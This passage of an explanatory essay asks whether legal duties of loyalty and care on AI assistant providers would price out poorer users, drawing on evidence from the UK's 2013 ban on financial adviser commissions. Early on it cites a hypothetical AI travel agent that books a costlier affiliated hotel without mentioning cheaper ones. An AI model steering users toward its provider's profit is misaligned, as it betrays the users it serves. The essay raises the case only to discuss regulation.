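# Do strict duties on AI assistants price out the people they are meant to protect? Lessons from the UK's ban on adviser commissions

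## What are duties of loyalty and care, and how could they price people out?

People in certain trusted roles, such as lawyers and trustees, owe legal duties of loyalty and care, and financial advisers owe versions of them. A duty of loyalty requires a professional to act in the client's interest and not to profit from conflicts of interest. A duty of care requires the professional to meet a standard of competence and diligence, and makes them liable for falling short. Many lawyers, researchers and consumer groups want the companies that offer AI assistants (the "providers") to owe both duties to their users. A common objection is that these duties cost money to meet, so the people with the least to spend would end up without help.

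A person with £15,000 in a savings account might ask a free AI assistant what to do with it. Around seven million savers hold £10,000 or more in cash and have not considered investing it, according to data from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, in MoneyWeek's *FCA launching targeted support to help savers with complex financial decisions*. The assistant may well tell her to clear expensive debts, keep a few months' spending in cash and put the rest in a cheap fund. This is reasonable general advice, but she cannot easily check whether it suits her or whether the provider gains from what she does next.

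### What a human adviser would owe her

A UK financial adviser would start more slowly. Before recommending anything, he would have to learn about his client's debts and income, when she will need the money, and how much of it she could stand to lose. His recommendation must be suitable, clearly explained and in her interests. *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026) describes rules that, from June 2027, will make it easier for a firm to advise on one decision without a full review of a client's finances, but the recommendation must still meet those three requirements. If the advice is unsuitable, she can complain and ask for compensation.

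Duties of loyalty and care protect a client against different failures. Suppose two funds hold the same shares. One charges 0.2% a year and pays the adviser nothing, while the other charges 1.2% and pays him £450 when she buys. If he recommends the more expensive fund for that payment, it costs her an extra £150 a year on a £15,000 investment. He has breached his duty of loyalty, even if his paperwork is perfect and he knows the market well.

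Now suppose he is paid only by her, and puts the whole £15,000 into shares without asking when she needs it. She had planned to use it as the deposit on a flat next spring, but the market falls by a fifth, leaving her with £12,000. A competent adviser would have asked, so he has breached a duty of care, even though he had no conflict of interest and gained nothing from the mistake. A ban on payments from fund companies would not have prevented this, just as a harder professional exam would not have stopped the sale of the more expensive fund.

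A lawyer who trades shares on information acquired while representing a client breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not the client suffers, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*. They want US law to put a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks for a user. Their example of a breach is an AI travel agent that books a costlier affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. For the duty of care, Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), would require competence matched to what a system was built to do and can do. A general chatbot would not have to perform like a chartered financial planner unless its provider had presented it as one.

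### Advice, guidance and the line between them

In the UK, what the saver can expect depends on the legal category of the help she gets. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation on a financial product, and only firms authorised by the regulator may give it. Guidance is information or general help without a personal recommendation. MoneyHelper, a free government-backed service, gives guidance. It can explain how a Stocks and Shares ISA (an account that shelters investments from tax) works, but it cannot recommend that she open one. If she acts on guidance and it turns out badly, she has no grounds for complaint against whoever gave it.

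An adviser can make a personal recommendation without using the word "recommend". Under the FCA's *Perimeter guidance on personal recommendations on retail investments* (2018), the test is whether a reasonable observer would think the adviser was presenting something as suitable for this customer, or as based on her circumstances. Parliament sets this boundary, which lawyers call the regulatory perimeter, and the FCA can only interpret it. Unauthorised companies can say less than authorised ones, because the law also restricts some advice on specific products that falls short of a personal recommendation.

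Since April 2026 there has been a category in between, called "targeted support". An authorised firm may suggest a course of action to a group of customers with shared characteristics, usually for free. In one example from the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review*, which is close to the saver's case, a firm suggests an ISA to a customer who holds too much cash.

If the saver types her age, salary and debts into an AI assistant and it replies with the name of a fund, the exchange looks much like a personal recommendation. The FCA has said publicly that a general-purpose assistant does not give its users regulated advice. Gareth Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, writes in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. In October 2026 the trade paper Professional Adviser reported an FCA board member's view that the boundary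 is blurring. For now, the saver should assume that she bears the risk.

### How commission made advice look free

Good human advice takes hours of work that somebody has to pay for. MoneyHelper says advisers usually charge £100 to £350 an hour, or 1–3% of the sum invested at the start plus 0.5–1% a year for ongoing advice. On £15,000, an initial fee of 1–3% is £150 to £450. At £200 an hour, that buys between 45 minutes and two and a quarter hours, and the fee has to cover the interview, the research, the written report and a share of the firm's insurance.

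Commission was the older way to pay for advice. The company that made a product paid the adviser who recommended it, then recovered the money from the customer through the product's charges. Suppose a customer invests £15,000 in a fund, and the fund company pays her adviser a 3% commission, or £450. To recover the money, the company charges her 1.5% a year when it could have charged 0.75%. If her balance stays level, the difference is £112.50 a year, so the company recovers the commission in four years. If the higher charge continues and she holds the fund for ten years, she pays £1,125 for the advice, although she never receives a bill for it.

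Commission hid the price, but it also let her pay in instalments, which matters to somebody with little spare cash. It also created a cross-subsidy, in which income from some customers, or from third parties, pays for serving others. A client with £150,000 brought in £4,500 at the same 3%, for work that probably took far less than ten times as long, and the surplus could cover an afternoon with a smaller saver. Buyers also paid for the time advisers spent with people who bought nothing. The free version of an AI assistant may rely on a similar cross-subsidy if subscribers or advertisers cover its costs.

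### The pricing-out argument

The case against strict duties runs through five steps, and each of them can fail.

1. A loyalty rule removes third-party income. The adviser can no longer take £450 from the fund company, so he has to ask the saver for it. But if the fund's charges fall by as much as the commission did, she is no poorer over time, and what remains to put her off is the sight of the bill, the need to pay it now, and the loss of any cross-subsidy she had enjoyed.
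2. A care rule raises costs. Some of these come with every client (longer interviews, fuller records, insurance against claims) and some with entry to the market (exams, authorisation). Firms that already worked carefully may notice little change, though, and a cost that a firm bears once can shrink to almost nothing when it has millions of customers.
3. Providers respond by charging more, choosing richer clients or leaving. They need not do any of these if they were earning enough to absorb the cost. A more trustworthy trade may also attract new customers, or a newcomer may find a cheaper way to comply.
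4. The people at the margin go without. Some of them, however, never had an adviser in the first place, and no rule can take away a service they did not use. Others may find a substitute that is nearly as good.
5. What they lose was worth having. This is false wherever the adviser was steering clients into products that cost them more than his help was worth.

Someone can therefore accept that fees rose and small clients left, and still deny that the rule hurt those clients. One can just as coherently hold that most people without advice never had any, but that the few who did lose it were harmed a great deal.

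If the price of advice rises from £200 to £450, the people who drop out are those who valued it at between those amounts. Each of them loses at most £250, provided they valued it correctly, but people can easily misjudge the value of financial advice. A saver who would pay at most £210 for advice that was really worth £2,000 to her loses £1,800 when the price goes up. If the advice would have put her in a bad fund, she gains from being priced out. Much of the disagreement about strict duties is about which case is more typical, and only evidence about the quality of the advice can settle it.

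### Why a standard can raise quality and shrink the market

Hayne Leland modelled this trade-off in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), which studied markets where sellers know how good they are and buyers do not. Since buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, every seller gets the same price, which reflects average quality. The best sellers leave because they can earn more elsewhere. That lowers average quality and the price, so more good sellers leave. A minimum standard interrupts this process by excluding the worst sellers.

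In formal terms, let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, let L be the minimum standard, and let q be the quality of the best seller who stays. The number of sellers is then q − L and their average quality is (q + L)/2. The market settles where the price buyers will pay for that average and that quantity equals what the best remaining seller could earn elsewhere:

p((q + L)/2, q − L) = R(q)

A higher minimum quality L raises average quality, which raises the price and draws in better sellers. It also excludes every seller below L. Whether the market grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger.

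An invented market of five advisers, who can each serve 100 clients, shows the pattern. Their advice is worth £0, £200, £400, £600 and £800 to a client, and they will quit for other work if the fee per client falls below £50, £100, £180, £450 and £720 respectively. Clients cannot tell which advisers are better, so the fee settles at the average worth of advice from those still in business. The net gain is what the advice is worth to clients minus what the advisers give up to provide it.

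| Minimum worth of advice | Advisers left | Clients served | Average worth, and fee | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 3 | 300 | £200 | £27,000 |
| £200 | 2 | 200 | £300 | £32,000 |
| £400 | 2 | 200 | £500 | £37,000 |
| £600 | 1 | 100 | £600 | £15,000 |

Each stricter rule raises both quality and the fee. The number of clients falls from 300 to 100. The net gain rises at first, because the rule removes an adviser whose help was worthless and makes room for one whose help is worth £600. It then falls sharply, because the strictest rule bans an adviser who could provide help worth £400 at a cost of £180.

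A client who can spare £250 buys advice only in the top row. The net gain adds up pounds regardless of whose they are. Leland's measure of welfare works the same way, so a standard can raise the total while taking advice away from the people with the least money.

Leland concluded that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best possible remedy, and that a profession left to set its own standard will probably set it too high. In the blog Healthcare Economist's worked version of the model, a standard does the most good when buyers care a lot about quality and keep buying when the price rises, and when quality is cheap to supply. But small savers seem likely to stop buying when the price rises, and good human advice seems expensive to supply. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a standard may or may not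 be desirable. He also showed that the case for licensing weakens if the better sellers have the least to gain by leaving the market.

The Stanford economist Jonathan Berk takes a harsher view, arguing that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans. He told Stanford GSB (2018), the university's business school, that "imposing standards to force them out reduces competition and raises prices". The top row of the table shows such a discount, with clients paying only £200 because one adviser in three is useless. But the discount protects clients only if they see the price and know roughly how likely the advice is to be bad. A saver who believes that her advice is free cannot demand a discount for that risk, so Berk's argument is weakest in the market that commission created.

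### Why compare with the UK

The UK's Retail Distribution Review is an unusually direct test of this argument. The question that the saver now types into an assistant is one that people used to take to an adviser. The reform removed commission on advised retail investments, raised the minimum qualifications for advisers and made charges clearer, with most of the rules in force by the end of 2012. The commission ban resembles a loyalty rule, and the higher qualifications resemble a care rule. Because the two were introduced together, it is hard to say how much of any effect came from each. According to the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review*, the regulator promised during the reform's development to check the results, and it hired outside consultants, Europe Economics, to keep the first review independent.

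Two main differences limit the comparison. An adviser spends hours on each new client, while an assistant's provider pays very little for one more answer. The assistant asked about the £15,000 also helps people with mostly non-financial matters, such as homework, rashes and disputes with landlords.

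## What did the UK's 2013 ban on commissions change for quality and price?

Before the ban, a UK adviser's pay depended on what the client bought. An investment bond, a lump-sum product issued by a life insurer, typically paid the adviser 5% to 7.5% of the sum invested. An ordinary fund paid 3% at the start and then 0.5% a year in trail commission. These figures come from Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014), an independent study commissioned by the FCA. On £20,000, an adviser could earn £1,500 at once from a bond, or £600 and then £100 a year from a fund, for much the same work.

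Insurers and fund companies therefore competed more for advisers' favour than for clients'. Firms already had to disclose commission in cash terms, yet many clients believed advice was free. Advisers had less training than members of other professions, and banks, which sold a large share of the bonds, repeatedly mis-sold investments.

The FSA launched its review in 2006 and published its aims in June 2007. A commission ban was not the obvious outcome at first. In April 2008 the regulator proposed a clean split between advice and sales, with only one type of adviser. By that November it wanted independent advisers to set their own charges, as Professional Adviser's *RDR u-turn proposes 'advised sales'* reported. The FSA's *Distribution of retail investments* (2010) extended this to every firm that advises the public on investments. Nearly two thirds of respondents on this point were in favour,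 though around half of the smaller adviser firms were against. The Treasury Committee later asked the regulator to consider a year's delay, but the FSA kept to the planned date of 31 December 2012 in its follow-up consultation, *Distribution of retail investments* (2011).

### The rules

Since the ban took effect, a firm that makes a personal recommendation on a retail investment may take payment only through charges it has set and agreed with the client. Under the FCA's current rules, *COBS 6.1A Adviser charging and remuneration*, it may not accept commission even if it plans to pass the money on to the client. The client can pay the adviser directly or tell a fund company or a platform (an online service that holds funds from many companies) to deduct the charge from the investment.

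The FSA also closed several ways round the ban. An adviser may not charge more for recommending one product than for a similar one. A company that advises on its own funds must charge separately for the advice, at roughly what the advice costs, so that profits on the funds cannot subsidise it. The FSA also banned "factoring", in which a fund company pays the adviser in full on day one and recovers the money from the client over several years. Some firms warned that this would cut off people with small regular savings from advice. The FSA replied that it had seen no real evidence of that, and let advisers themselves accept payment in instalments on regular savings plans.

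In its guidance, the FSA told advisers to consider whether their help would still be of value to a client after all the charges, and said it would not expect a firm to advise somebody for whom the cost made advice a bad deal. An adviser who followed this guidance would therefore turn some small savers away.

The minimum qualification for advisers rose from Level 3, equivalent to A-levels, to Level 4, roughly the first year of a degree. Banks and product providers asked for a lower standard for simplified advice, arguing that training costs would make a cheap service unprofitable. The FSA refused because it wanted higher standards across the industry and thought two levels could confuse clients.

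Advisers also had to call themselves "independent" or "restricted", hand over a written price list before advising, and state the total charge in pounds. They could charge a yearly fee only if they provided a continuing service or the client was paying into a product over time. From April 2014, platforms had to charge their customers openly for new business and could no longer rely on payments from fund companies.

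| Rule | In force | Duty it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| No commission on advised investments | End of 2012 | Loyalty |
| Same advice charge for similar products; separate charge for advice on a firm's own funds | End of 2012 | Loyalty |
| Level 4 qualification and continuing training | End of 2012 | Care |
| Independent advisers must consider the full range of products | End of 2012 | Mostly care |
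| Written price list, total in pounds, "independent" or "restricted" label | End of 2012 | Neither alone, but it helps clients to spot a conflict |
| Platforms charge customers, with no payments from fund companies | April 2014 | Loyalty |

The table omits the most basic duties because UK advisers already had to make suitable recommendations in the client's best interests. The reform added a harder exam and a ban on one kind of conflict of interest, so its results cannot show what happens when a trade first becomes subject to those basic duties.

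### What the FSA left out

Commission stayed legal on sales where nobody gives a personal recommendation. Respondents to the FSA's consultation saw no clear room for bias in such sales. The FSA allowed commission on them for the time being and promised further work, but it recognised the risk that firms would relabel advice to keep earning commission. It therefore ruled that a firm cannot advise for "free" and then take commission for arranging the purchase. *The FCA'S rules on secret profits*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, explains that an accountant who introduces a client to an investment without recommending it can still take a payment under FCA rules, although the client might sue.

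The FSA also left commission in place for mortgages, for "basic advice" (a cut-down service on simple, low-cost products) and for insurance that pays out on death or illness. For that insurance, the FSA's *Pure protection sales by retail investment firms* instead required investment advisers to disclose their pay. But the FSA barred commission on new pension schemes that employers set up for their staff, with or without advice.

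Advisers could also keep receiving trail commission on investments sold before the ban. Survey data reported by Europe Economics show that in spring 2014 advisers still drew about 22% of their revenue from older investment business and 14% from commission on other products, so more than a third of their income was outside the new system. In 2026 the FCA opened a discussion about the future of trail commission, as part of proposals that would leave the adviser charging rules unchanged. Since April 2026 those rules have mostly not applied to targeted support, the new service between guidance and advice.

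### One £20,000 investment under each system

Suppose a client invests £20,000 in a share fund through an adviser and a platform. The table below applies each rate from Europe Economics' illustration to the full £20,000, without allowing for growth.

| | Commission, 2012 | Adviser charge, low end, 2014 | Adviser charge, high end, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, at the start | £600 | £200 | £600 |
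| Adviser, each year | £100 | £100 | £200 |
| Fund company, each year | £150 | £108 | £132 |
| Platform, each year | £50 | £58 | £100 |
| Total over ten years | £3,600 | £2,860 | £4,920 |

In 2012 she hands over £20,000, and £600 of it goes to the adviser as an initial charge. The fund company takes 1.5% a year, or £300, from which it pays the adviser £100 and the platform £50. The commission appears in her paperwork, but nobody asks her to approve it as the price of advice. The adviser keeps getting his £100 a year even if she never hears from him again.

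In 2014 the adviser tells her how he charges before he starts. He then quotes a fee between £200 and £600, which she has to agree to. She can pay it from her bank account or have the platform deduct it from the £20,000, in which case she still may not feel it as a bill. The fund company's charge is now about £108 to £132 a year, and she pays the platform separately. If she no longer wants a yearly review, she can cancel it and save £100 to £200 a year.

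She pays for the advice under both systems, and the money can come out of her investment either way. But she now approves the amount, and it no longer depends on which product he picks. In 2012 he could have earned £900 more up front by selling her a bond.

One conflict of interest remained after the ban. Most advisers charged a percentage of the sum invested, and many collected it only if the client invested. An adviser on those terms earns up to £600 if a client invests £20,000, and nothing if he tells her to pay off her credit cards with it.

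### Did advisers recommend different products?

Europe Economics set out how each rule should change the market, chose indicators for each effect, and compared the figures before and after. It used sales and revenue data that firms report to the FCA, market research and 25 interviews with firms. It had no comparison group, because the ban applied to every adviser from the same day. Over the same period, banks were leaving the advice market, platforms were growing, workplace pensions became automatic for many employees from October 2012, and savers were recovering from the financial crisis.

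According to the review, 60% of the money going into retail funds in January 2012 went into the most expensive version, or "share class", of the fund. By May 2014 that figure had fallen to 20%. But fund companies had launched cheaper share classes with the commission removed, so much of the shift could have happened even if advisers had kept recommending the same funds.

Changes in the types of product sold are better evidence. Quarterly sales of investment bonds through advisers' platforms fell from £1.0 billion in spring 2010 to £0.2 billion four years later. Sales of investment trusts on those platforms more than doubled after late 2012. These trusts are listed companies that hold a portfolio of investments, and they had never paid commission. Inflows to tracker funds, which copy a market index at low cost, also rose sharply at the start of 2013.

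Banks had sold many of the bonds, so their departure explains part of the fall. But they began leaving well before the deadline, while sales changed abruptly around it. Bond sales jumped just before the ban, perhaps because some sellers wanted a last round of commission, though many insurers also had no replacement product ready. If advisers had been choosing bonds on their merits, ending commission should have had little effect on sales. Europe Economics concluded that the ban had reduced bias, which seems right, although the exact size of the reduction is unknown.

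The accounting firm KPMG, in work for a panel that represents firms to the FCA, suggested that the ban could create a new bias. If clients will accept only a certain total cost, an adviser can recommend a cheap fund to leave more room for their own fee. Europe Economics pointed out that money was still flowing into funds of funds, which are relatively expensive, so advisers had not entirely abandoned costly products. Some advisers may still have had this bias, but a client steered into a cheap fund is usually better off than one steered into a needlessly expensive bond.

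Fund companies also looked for other ways to pay advisers. In 2013 the FCA found that a significant proportion of the product companies and advisory firms it examined had agreements that could break its rules, including some that would work much like commission. It issued tighter guidance in January 2014.

### What happened to charges

Europe Economics reported that product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commission. Charges on a typical share fund fit this finding. The fund used to charge 1.5% a year, of which 0.5% went to the adviser, 0.25% to the platform and 0.75% to the fund company. The new commission-free versions charged roughly 0.54% to 0.71%.

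Fund charges no longer included commission, but across all funds it is less clear that fund companies gave up much of their own share. They had been keeping anywhere from about 0.4% to 0.75%, because large distributors took a bigger cut and some types of fund had always been cheaper. The new charges show no marked change from that range.

Better evidence that savings from lower commissions reach customers comes from Israel, where the government cut commissions in 2013 by different amounts for different types of fund. These differences gave Sokolinski (2023), in *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, the comparison group that the UK lacked. Fund charges fell substantially, and more money flowed into the funds as a result. But Israel reduced commissions instead of replacing them with fees, so the study cannot show what British clients pay in total.

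Advisers' own charges did not fall. Initial charges of 1% to 3% were broadly in line with the old 3% commission. Ongoing charges ran from 0.5% to 1% a year, compared with trail commission of 0.5% to 0.75%, so at least some clients were paying more. Europe Economics expected that wealthier clients were paying less, because firms had stopped using them to subsidise less wealthy ones, but it had no direct evidence.

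Price competition among advisers was weak. Clients cared more about trust than cost, and they could not easily judge the quality of what they bought. Prices were also less clear than the FSA had intended. The FCA's *Retail investment advice* (2014), which covered checks on 110 firms, found that disclosure had improved but that a significant proportion still failed to state the full cost of ongoing services in pounds. Average profit per adviser rose by around 36% between 2011 and 2013, to £41,826, although the departure of less profitable firms may explain some of the increase.

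People who invested without an adviser did better. In one illustration, a customer of a do-it-yourself platform paid 1.35% a year before the reform and between 0.9% and 1.35% after it. These customers were more willing to shop around, and they could compare prices once platforms had to show them separately. Price disclosure did little for advised clients, most of whom were not comparing advisers.

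Europe Economics could not say whether the total cost of investing with advice had risen or fallen, as the wide range in the £20,000 example suggests. Fedorova's *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year* reports that a later study by the accountants Grant Thornton put the cost at 2.56% a year, down from 2.86% in December 2012. That saves £60 a year on £20,000. Morningstar's *Fund Fees Drop 20% But Investors Still Flock to Passives* reports a sharper fall in fund charges alone, and a move into tracker-style funds. But fund charges used to include the adviser's commission, so clients now pay some of that difference elsewhere.

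The German fund industry's association is more sceptical. BVI (2023) found that investors' returns did not improve after commission bans, and suggested that clients may be paying the same distribution costs separately. The association has an obvious interest in the answer, but the British figures are compatible with a weak version of its claim: most of the old commission turned into a fee, and clients saved a modest amount.

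### What it cost firms to comply

| Industry-wide cost | Forecast before the reform | Europe Economics' estimate in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | £638–822 million | £496–825 million |
| Each year | £178–220 million | £114–171 million |

The later estimate's midpoint was just under 10% below the forecast for one-off costs and just under 30% below it for yearly costs. The forecast was based on a survey with more than 1,100 responses and the later estimate on about 25 interviews, so the difference between them is less certain than the rough size of the costs.

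Product companies bore the largest one-off costs, mostly for new computer systems. Advisers' main expense was exams and training. Their yearly costs were £71–81 million, or about £2,500 for each of the roughly 30,000 advisers then working. This is a rough estimate because the two figures don't cover quite the same firms. An adviser charging 1% a year would recover £2,500 from one client with £250,000, or from about a dozen clients with £20,000 each, which is still a manageable number.

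The extra cost of complying with the rules seems to be the weaker part of the argument that they price out small clients. Small clients were affected more by advisers' loss of third-party income, which estimates of compliance costs leave out because it changes who pays for advice.

### What two years of data could not show

The ban was less than two years old when Europe Economics published its review, and the FCA said that a full assessment would take much longer. It was too early to know how clients' investments had turned out or whether adviser charges would settle at a lower level. Europe Economics did not test the advice itself. It inferred better quality from better-qualified advisers and less biased product sales, but accepted that a harder exam does not guarantee better conduct.

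By 2016 the FCA and the Treasury were more confident, crediting the reform with "major improvements to the quality of financial advice" (quoted by the German consumer federation vzbv, 2017). They were judging their own policy, and the evidence the FCA gathered later is more mixed. Its *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reports that 97.9% of advisers met the professional standards. It also reports that client satisfaction and trust had risen, but only since 2017, four years after the ban.

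The FSA had expected clients to hold their investments for longer after the ban, because commission gave advisers a reason to move people from one product to another. By 2020 holding periods had barely changed outside pensions, where the law had also changed. The FCA also found that competition between advice firms was still not working well for consumers, and that firms faced little pressure to offer cheaper services.

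The FCA's most direct test of quality covered advice to people who wanted to exchange a guaranteed workplace pension for a lump sum to invest. When it checked firms' files, it found suitable advice in 60% of cases in 2018, up from a low of 47%, and advice that appeared unsuitable in 17%. It had chosen the firms because it had concerns, so the figures do not describe advisers in general. But these advisers worked under the commission ban and the higher exam standard. Many also had a conflict of interest that the ban did not cover, because they earned their fee only if the client went ahead with the transfer. In October 2020 the FCA banned that arrangement too, with some exceptions.

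## Who receives financial advice in the UK since the ban?

The UK has fewer investment advisers than it had in 2010, but the share of adults who take advice has risen since 2017, when the FCA's survey figures begin. Most people who take advice are over 55, and they typically have far more money than the saver with £15,000.

### Adviser numbers before and after 2012

The FCA published yearly counts of people advising on retail investments, from before and after the ban, in reply to a freedom of information request. The number fell 30% in three years, from 49,599 in 2010 to 37,651 in 2012 and 34,536 in 2013. It then stayed close to 34,500 until 2016 and rose to 37,237 by 2022.

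About four fifths of the fall in adviser numbers came before 2013. Miller reports in *Countdown to RDR sent adviser numbers down 9%, says APFA* that advice firms had 27,080 advisers in 2009, 26,339 in 2011 and 23,865 in 2012. The ban could still have contributed, because firms had known the rules since 2010 and advisers had time to retire or change jobs.

The number of advisers rose slightly from 31,132 at the end of 2012 to 32,690 in July 2013, according to FCA figures that use a different method from the yearly count. Private Banker International reported that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had forecast that only 20,000 would remain in 2013.

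### Why published counts differ

Counts of UK financial advisers for the same year can differ by 10,000 or more, mostly because they cover different firms. At the end of 2019, 27,557 people advised on investments at firms whose main business is financial advice, according to the FCA's 2020 evaluation. Banks, investment managers, stockbrokers and other firms employed another 8,844 advisers, for a total of 36,401.

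Recent adviser counts vary in the same way. Firms' returns to the FCA for 2025 gave 37,517 advisers in all firms (Financial Planning Today) but 26,435 in advice firms alone (Panayi, *Adviser firm revenue reaches £8.38bn in 2025*). The FCA's *Information on number of firms authorised to give financial planning advice* (2026) gives 38,426 for the same year, including firms that held permission to advise for only part of it. The FCA (2026) also counted 31,165 individuals giving personal recommendations on retail investments that February. This lower figure seems to come from the FCA's register of named people, whereas the returns add up the staff that each firm reports.

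The change in adviser numbers also depends on the starting date. In its 2020 evaluation, the FCA reported a 4% rise since 2012, from about 35,000. That baseline probably comes from a survey in the summer of 2012, by which time many advisers had already left. The FSA's estimate for the end of 2011 was 40,566, and its count a year later was 31,132. The 2019 total is therefore about 10% below the end-2011 figure but 17% above the end-2012 figure. Both percentages are approximate because the methods differ, but only the comparison with 2011 includes the people who left just before the ban.

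### The banks' withdrawal

Banks and building societies employed 8,658 advisers at the end of 2011, about a fifth of the total. They accounted for about two fifths of the fall in adviser numbers during 2012. By October 2014 they had 3,182 advisers, according to Financial Reporter's *Bank adviser numbers drop 11%*. In 2019 they had 2,928, while advice firms had grown from 20,453 advisers at the end of 2012 to 27,557.

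The move from bank branches to advice firms probably changed who got advice. Bank advisers could meet customers who had come in about something else. In interviews for the FCA's 2020 evaluation, some people recalled that branch staff used to encourage them to get help with financial planning. People who want to use an advice firm have to find one themselves, and in 2024 two in five unadvised adults who might need support agreed they would not know where to start. Only 0.6% of adults took advice from a bank or building society that year, compared with 6.4% from an advice firm.

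Adviser numbers do not measure how many small savers the banks used to advise. Some of the advice those savers lost was bad, given the banks' record of mis-selling.

### How many adults take advice

The best evidence on clients is Financial Lives, a survey that the FCA has run four times. Nearly 18,000 people answered the latest full round, the *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025). The FCA counts a person as advised if they received regulated advice on investments, saving into a pension or retirement planning in the past 12 months. The advice can come from an advice firm, a bank, an insurer or an automated service.

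| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took regulated advice in the past year | 6.2% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Took none, but may need support | 25% | 25% | 28% | 29% |

In 2024, 4.6 million people received financial advice, up from 3.2 million in 2017. The FCA's 2020 evaluation put the 2020 share at about 8%, which the FCA has since revised to 7.3%. The small rise between 2022 and 2024 is within the survey's margin of error. Use of automated advice rose from 0.7% to 1.5% of adults between 2020 and 2024, so the share who saw a human adviser rose by less than the share in the table.

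The number of clients that advice firms reported in their returns also rose, from 3.58 million in 2020 to 4.16 million in 2025, although the FCA changed how it classified firms in the final year.

The survey began four years after the ban, so it cannot show whether more or fewer people took advice when advisers earned commission. The rise since 2017 could be a recovery from a low point or an increase above the old level.

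### Who the clients are

Of the characteristics the FCA reports, wealth is the one by which the use of financial advice varies most. Its 2020 evaluation found that 17% of adults with more than £10,000 to invest had taken advice in the past year, rising to 25% of those with £100,000 to £250,000 and 38% of those with more than £250,000. The average advised customer had over £150,000 under advice.

The 2024 survey allows a finer breakdown by wealth. The FCA puts everyone with at least £10,000 who took no advice into its "may need support" group, so the rest of each wealth band from £10,000 up must have taken advice. Wealth here means savings and investments, excluding property and most modern pension pots.

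| Savings and investments | Share of adults | Took advice in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to £20,000 | 10% | 6% |
| £20,000 to £50,000 | 12% | 11% |
| £50,000 to £100,000 | 8% | 15% |
| £100,000 to £250,000 | 8% | 24% |
| £250,000 or more | 6% | 34% |

The saver with £15,000 is in the top row, where about one person in seventeen took advice. Multiplying the two columns suggests that people with £100,000 or more make up more than half of those who took advice, though they are about a third of those with at least £10,000. This is approximate because a quarter of respondents did not say how much they had.

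Two thirds of adults with £250,000 or more also took no advice that year. Some of them had probably paid for one-off advice in an earlier year and felt no need to repeat it.

In 2024, 10% of men and 8% of women took advice. The gap by income was larger, with 4% of adults in households with less than £15,000 a year taking advice, against 13% in households with £50,000 or more. Differences in savings largely explain both gaps. Some 49% of men and 39% of women have £10,000 or more, so for both sexes there is about one advised person for every five people with that much money. The ratio is also close to one in five in the poorest and the richest households. More than half of adults in the poorest households have less than £1,000 saved, and an investment adviser could do little for them at any price.

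About 15% of adults aged 55 to 74 took advice, compared with 2% of those under 25. In the FCA's 2025 survey of advice firms, 69% of clients mainly sought advice about pensions or retirement. Women who took advice alone made up 29% of clients and couples 31%, so about 40% were men on their own.

According to the same survey, 88% of clients pay for ongoing advice, and in every age group 1% or fewer use "streamlined" help, a shorter service for one need. Yet the people the FCA interviewed for its 2020 evaluation mostly wanted help with a single decision, such as opening an ISA that holds shares, though they did want ongoing support for managing a portfolio.

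### What a small client costs

In the FCA's 2020 evaluation, firms put the fixed cost of taking on a client at around £1,000, mainly because of the time it takes to gather information about that person's finances. The average initial charge was 2.4% of the sum invested. The charge therefore covers the cost only if:

0.024 × sum invested ≥ £1,000

This gives a minimum of £41,667, or roughly £42,000.

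| Sum invested | Initial charge at 2.4% | Charge minus £1,000 cost | Ongoing charge at 0.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | £360 | −£640 | £120 |
| £25,000 | £600 | −£400 | £200 |
| £42,000 | £1,008 | £8 | £336 |
| £150,000 | £3,600 | £2,600 | £1,200 |
| £250,000 | £6,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 |

Ten clients with £25,000 each pay a total of £6,000 in initial charges, the same as one client with £250,000. Each client costs the firm £1,000 to take on, so it loses £4,000 on the ten smaller clients and makes £5,000 on the larger one.

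A firm could accept an early loss and recover it through the ongoing charge, which averaged 0.8% a year. On £25,000 that is £200 a year, enough to make up the £400 shortfall in two years if the yearly reviews cost nothing. One firm told the FCA that good software could cut the preparation for a review from six hours to 45 minutes. At six hours, £200 works out at £33 an hour, well below what advisers usually charge. At 45 minutes it is £267 an hour, so keeping a small client could become profitable even if the initial advice lost money.

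The minimum is probably above £42,000, because the £1,000 does not appear to include writing up the recommendation, which firms described as one of the most expensive regulatory requirements. Streamlined advice saves little, because the adviser still has to gather much of the same information. Many firms had considered offering it and decided it would not be profitable. Some had launched it and then stopped because few customers wanted it.

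An adviser can also serve only a limited number of clients. Miller, in *Ten things the Cass Business School found out about your sector*, describes research done soon after the ban in which an average adviser needed £220,000 a year in revenue, or about 150 clients with £150,000 each paying £1,500 a year. In the FCA's 2025 survey the typical adviser still has 150 clients, but each has £250,000 and brings in £2,000 a year. Share prices and the cost of living rose a good deal over that period, so advisers may have shifted towards wealthier clients by less than those figures suggest. But 150 clients with £25,000 each would bring in only £30,000 a year at the average ongoing charge. A busy adviser would therefore prefer a wealthier client even when a less wealthy client's fees would cover the cost of advising her, and firms told the FCA that they had a steady supply of wealthier clients.

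Some firms make this preference a rule. In a voluntary FCA survey of 311 firms in 2019, 40% had a formal minimum for new customers. Apart from a few automated services, firms without a minimum did not on average serve people with less money than firms with one.

A flat fee would cover a firm's costs on small clients, but £1,000 is 6.7% of £15,000. The FCA asked unadvised adults who might need support what they would pay for advice on £10,000, £25,000 or £50,000. About a quarter would pay nothing. Most of the others expected to pay at most £250, whichever amount they were asked about, which is a quarter of what it costs a firm just to take on a client.

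### How large is the advice gap?

The advice gap is the number of people who would benefit from advice but do not get it. Nobody can directly observe who would benefit, so each estimate relies on something easier to count, and estimates range from no gap to most of the adult population.

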